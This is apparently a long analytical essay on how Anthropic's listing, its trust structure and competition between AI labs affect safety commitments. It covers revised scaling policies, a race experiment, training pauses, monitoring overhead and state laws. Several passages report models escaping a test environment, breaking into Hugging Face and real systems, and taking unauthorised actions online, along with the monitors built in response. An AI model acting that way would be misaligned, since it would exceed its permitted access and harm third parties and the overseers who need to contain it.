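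Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation would indicate that the market preferred safety over speed. But investors buy the whole company, including its models, staff, growth and governance. The price they pay is roughly:

price = value under ordinary governance × (1 − governance discount)

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Investors could have arrived at that price by thinking the company's structure didn't affect its value, or by thinking an ordinary company with the same business would be worth $2 trillion and taking off 25% because directors could sacrifice profit. They might also have valued Anthropic above an ordinary company, if they thought the structure would prevent disasters or help keep staff.

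In spring 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Both companies were public benefit corporations with guardians, so both valuations could have included a discount for that structure, and comparing them doesn't show whether investors applied one.

The later trading adds little information. Anthropic's value rose from below $1.5 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion in about two weeks, with no charter change that would explain it. A governance discount of 5% would be far smaller than that rise.

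PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated governance as an open question before Anthropic published its prospectus. PitchBook scored governance at 8.0 and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of anything it rated. The possible fall was five times the possible rise. However, this uncertainty covered founder control as well as the trust, and some investors may worry far more about being outvoted by founders than about the mission.

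An unexpected announcement by Anthropic that it was strengthening or abolishing the trust would be a better test, because investors would not already have allowed for it. Researchers could compare how Anthropic's shares moved that day with how similar companies' shares moved, though they would still have to rule out other news.

The listing could increase pressure from employees even if investors do not discount the shares because of Anthropic's governance. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to ask investors for patience in its first years on the market while it burned billions of dollars. Employees who own shares can now see every day how a cautious decision affects their wealth. Applying the Harvard Law Review chapter's theory to Anthropic would therefore mean watching what its researchers do after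 a costly refusal, as well as how its shareholders vote.

### Other companies with a mission

The few public benefit corporations (PBCs) that trade on a stock market are much smaller than Anthropic. Ortutay names the software company Veeva Systems, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Veeva is the most useful example because it listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so its shareholders had to vote on the change. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Shareholders evidently didn't expect the change to cost them much, but that may be because they expected Veeva to carry on as before.

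Lemonade's shares more than doubled on their first day of trading in 2020 and later fell below the offering price, though its legal form had not changed. These companies' performance probably depends far more on demand for software, glasses and insurance than on the wording of their charters. Their missions also rarely require them to hold back their main product, whereas a frontier lab's mission might.

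In a paper that Fried and Reiter cite, the legal scholars Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon were sceptical that public benefit corporation status moves directors away from maximising shareholder value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the business judgment rule already makes that status nearly redundant for directors who want to help the public.

Better reporting could help outsiders tell whether a PBC behaves differently, but a public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor who directs the university's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about it. Gadinis was more hopeful about listed companies, because investors will ask about safety and managers will want their trust. The most informative report would list the profitable things the company declined to do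 and estimate what each refusal cost.

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the main example of guardians outside AI. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

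Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the following months, though other events could have caused part of that fall. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli business the permanent right to sell the ice cream. It later moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, which introduced term limits that made three of the directors ineligible to continue.

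Ben & Jerry's independent board changed a decision, but the change lasted only until the parent company fought back. Fried and Reiter could find only three companies with both outside investors and guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are a warning, but three cases are too few to establish how often such structures fail.

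Companies controlled by foundations are more common in Europe, and research has found them relatively profitable. Many have missions that depend on that profit. For example, the foundation that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk uses its income to fund medical research, so it seldom has a reason to turn down profitable business. The Harvard Law Review chapter reports that foundation control seems to work best when the foundation's directors stay somewhat separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as its owners. The chapter gives two reasons to doubt that Anthropic's trustees would develop that sense of ownership. They serve one-year terms, and two of the first five had already left without being replaced when the chapter was written.

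## What competition has done to safety promises and spending

A trust or foundation may be able to hold a lab to its promises, but competition affects how much the lab gives up by keeping them. Nobody can observe the same lab with and without competitors, so the evidence of how competition affects safety is indirect.

### A race between strangers

In an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple AI race online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, each playing a company against one other. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid points:

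| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

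These rules make a single shortcut very tempting. Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once in a nine-round race, she wins by half a step, and even in the 90% version her chance of a setback is only 10%, so her expected score rises to about 99. If both players always choose Unsafe, each expects about 7 points in the 90% version. In the 10% version each expects 61, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, so the players hardly face a dilemma.

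Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data didn't support them. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The finding in the paper's title came from a post hoc exploratory analysis. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds rose by about a third for each step a player was behind. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excluded first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds fell slightly with each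 step behind. The evidence that people copy an unsafe rival is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. The researchers also didn't choose at random who fell behind. Players fell behind because of their earlier choices, which may also explain their later ones. Giving some players a random head start would better test the effect of being behind. The game also leaves out harm to strangers, along with the regulators, reputations and employees that restrain real companies. Still, it suggests that people in a race may take shortcuts even at great risk to themselves.

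### Anthropic's promise to pause

The labs' written policies are more direct evidence of competition's effect, because companies date their revisions and usually explain them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models outpaced its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

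Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which widened over time, according to the footnotes traced in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, it could also do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the promise already depended on the behaviour of ordinary rivals more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

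Anthropic also narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025, the same month the standard first took effect, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't depend much on employees stealing a model. That may be correct, but the standard doesn't bind Anthropic tightly if the company can change it just as it takes effect.

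On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pause commitment. Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military uses of Claude the same day, and within a few days Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions on a customer. That refusal put a contract at risk, and later much more, but if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment, it could have fallen behind competitors and lost its place among the leading labs.

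Anthropic's main explanation, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

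Competition wasn't the only reason. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong case that the danger was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The political climate in the United States had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

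A company that found its promise inconvenient might have given the same explanation. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen". If its account is sincere, the company changed its policy because it expected to lose ground to rivals if it paused.

Anthropic's current policy ties the company's strongest promises to what its rivals do. These promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

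| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or beat their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

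The last promise isn't limited to highly capable models. None of the three promises requires a delay when Anthropic is tied with a careless rival, the situation in which race models predict the most dangerous haste. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to whoever runs the company.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. This was partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to promise less.

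### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

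Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets the company consider other publicly available models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already on sale.

Even if every lab reasons this way correctly, the public could still be worse off. Suppose five labs sell models that could each help a criminal carry out the same attack, and none has safeguards. If one lab adds them, the criminal uses another lab's model, so each lab can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference. But if all five labs added safeguards, the criminal would have none of these models to use.

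The argument works much less well for accidents inside a lab. When an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, another company's weak safeguards would not have excused it. A lab prevents such accidents by containing its own models, whatever its competitors do. Google's framework partly reflects this. Google doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for deploying a model that might misbehave on its own, although it compares its protection against theft with other companies'.

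### What labs have copied from each other

Competition has also spread safety practices. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt such a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later grew to twelve developers, including Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

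Anthropic counts this as a success for its race to the top, but some of the credit belongs to METR, an outside evaluator. In a document on its legal duties, OpenAI traced the idea of responsible scaling policies to a METR proposal. METR has no AI model to sell, so labs may have been following an independent expert as much as a competitor.

Copying a safeguard is stronger evidence than copying a document, because a safeguard takes engineering work and can annoy customers. Anthropic reports that some companies have adopted filters against biological weapons like the ones it switched on in May 2025. Other practices began at other labs, such as the system card, a report on a model's dangers and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and such reports are now common. Outside testing has also spread. By August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing new models from Anthropic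 and OpenAI, and had reported that some took unauthorised actions on the internet.

Google's update came less than two months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a retreat that other labs could easily have copied. The analysis of version 3.1 judged it an improvement overall, with a new tier of lower danger thresholds and stronger security, but found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. This is one company's update, but it doesn't look like the start of a general collapse in safety commitments.

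### OpenAI slows down

In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI connected the decision to the Hugging Face breach and to early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. A significant number of research projects involving Astra or hacking also stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

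OpenAI paused frontier training for two weeks while under commercial pressure. 刘 (Liu, 2026), in the Chinese article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("OpenAI brakes hard, pausing frontier training for two weeks"), relayed reports that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Revenue had risen 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, less than 60% of Anthropic's, while the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This gave OpenAI good reason to keep training, so the pause suggests that it does not always put the race first.

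The pause is still weak evidence about what a lab will do before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI slowed down after an embarrassing accident, and Sam Altman said it still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. Liu also quoted online sceptics who suspected that a lab could use a safety pause as an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell a real safety pause from an excuse.

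Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, even though it too had found that its models had broken into real systems during testing. By November, Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks. It may have been following OpenAI's example, but it also had its own incidents to learn from.

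### Testing time, staff and computing power

Labs can keep their promises on paper while putting less effort into them, and one measure of that effort is the time they allow for testing. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that some testers now got days instead of months, and that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its launch in 2023.

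OpenAI's shorter testing periods seem to match what race models predict, and competition probably contributed to them. But OpenAI had also automated many of its tests, and it was releasing models more often, so each one differed less from the last. A week of automated testing might find more problems than a month of manual testing. Automation can't fully replace time, though, because some dangers appear only after people have used a model for weeks.

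Staff numbers are no easier to interpret. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, saying that the team still existed, with research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement all reporting to its head of safety. Both sides agreed that senior staff in different teams were now responsible for different risks, and apparently nobody had lost a job. A headcount would have shown no change, although it may matter a great deal whether one team sees all the risks together.

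Computing power is harder to relabel, since a chip running a safety experiment can't serve a customer at the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

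In August 2026, OpenAI published another figure of about 20%, this time for the extra computing required by new monitoring software. The software examines a model's internal activity as it works and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this figure and that OpenAI had made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. OpenAI had not used such monitoring on the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

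Liu reported an estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, with considerable variation between tasks. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", but if the monitored work made up half of a lab's computing, monitoring would add only 10% to the total. A lab short of chips would still notice the extra computing, and OpenAI accepted it when its rivals had not announced anything similar.

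Figures like these are rare, and they don't add up to a safety budget. Gan's race model uses an assumed 5% for the share of computing power that labs put into safety research, because there was no measured share to use. Labs also have no common definition of safety spending. One lab could count all its work on getting models to follow instructions, while another could leave out any work that also improved its products. The first would report a much larger safety budget even if the two did identical work.

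It would help if AI companies used consistent definitions to report each year what share of their computing power goes to safety research, how many people work almost entirely on it, and how many days outside testers get with each finished model. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could go further and commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each in its AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D each. Independent graders have had to rely mostly on what companies choose to reveal, so a company that publishes more can score better without being any safer. Still, the grades differed a lot among companies competing with one another, so competition evidently leaves managers considerable room to choose how they handle safety.

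### Car inspections and airlines

Older industries have much better data. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. The owner of a dirty car wants it to pass, while the pollution harms everyone else. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. These facilities may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't as good as an experiment, but the loss of customers is a plausible reason for the leniency.

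An AI lab that filters out misuse is in a similar position. Customers whom the filter blocks can move to a laxer competitor, and the people it protects aren't customers. The comparison doesn't fit accuracy or data security well, because there the buyer wants a strict supplier. It may fit AI auditors best. If labs could choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who failed too many models might lose business, like the strict garage. Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. Its outside reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve them.

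Airlines are a more hopeful example. The United States opened its airlines to much fiercer competition in 1978, and flying continued to get safer. But competition can also reduce profits, and *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), which compared the profits and safety records of 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986, found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, especially among smaller carriers. That suggests companies may economise on safety when money is short, which is a concern for AI because OpenAI lost more than $12 billion in a quarter.

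Airlines had a regulator that could ground their planes and customers whose own lives were at risk. Both restraints were weaker for frontier labs in 2026. The garages also had a regulator, but it relied on competing businesses to do the inspections. Competition seems to do more damage when buyers benefit from lax standards and nobody independent checks the result.

### Attempts to bind everyone

By mid-2026 many people inside the labs wanted limits that would apply to every lab. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

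Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's more detailed plan in November would also let the government block risky training, though he still opposed a general pause. The part of the plan that deals most directly with competition is a proposed wait before a new model could help build its successor. If one lab finishes such a model in January and another in March, and both must wait 75 days, the first keeps its two-month lead. A foreign lab outside the law's reach would gain on both, which is why the employees' letter asked for an international effort.

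Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI endorsed combining government action with agreements between labs. It made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and promised to publish those on pacing later.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and accepted audits and safety controls in four layers. But Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the audits can reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from speeding up.

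The audits may be a little more useful than that suggests. A later agreement on speed would depend on early warning that a lab had started racing, just as restraint does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Auditors could provide that warning if they tracked how fast each lab was advancing, rather than checking only that safety controls were in place.

California and the European Union have made some safety promises legally enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act has a code of practice with similar expectations, and New York has passed its own law, the RAISE Act.

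Maximum fines differ widely between California and the EU. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, the maximum would be nearly $140 million.

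A law of this kind also gives a company a reason to promise less. Developers largely write their own frameworks, and California lets them change one if they publish the new version and explain why. A company can therefore legally replace a demanding promise that it would be illegal to break. Anthropic and OpenAI have both put their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and that the legal document applies the relevant parts of the framework. If a practice appears only in the voluntary policy, a lab that falls behind its rivals can probably still drop it without breaking these laws.
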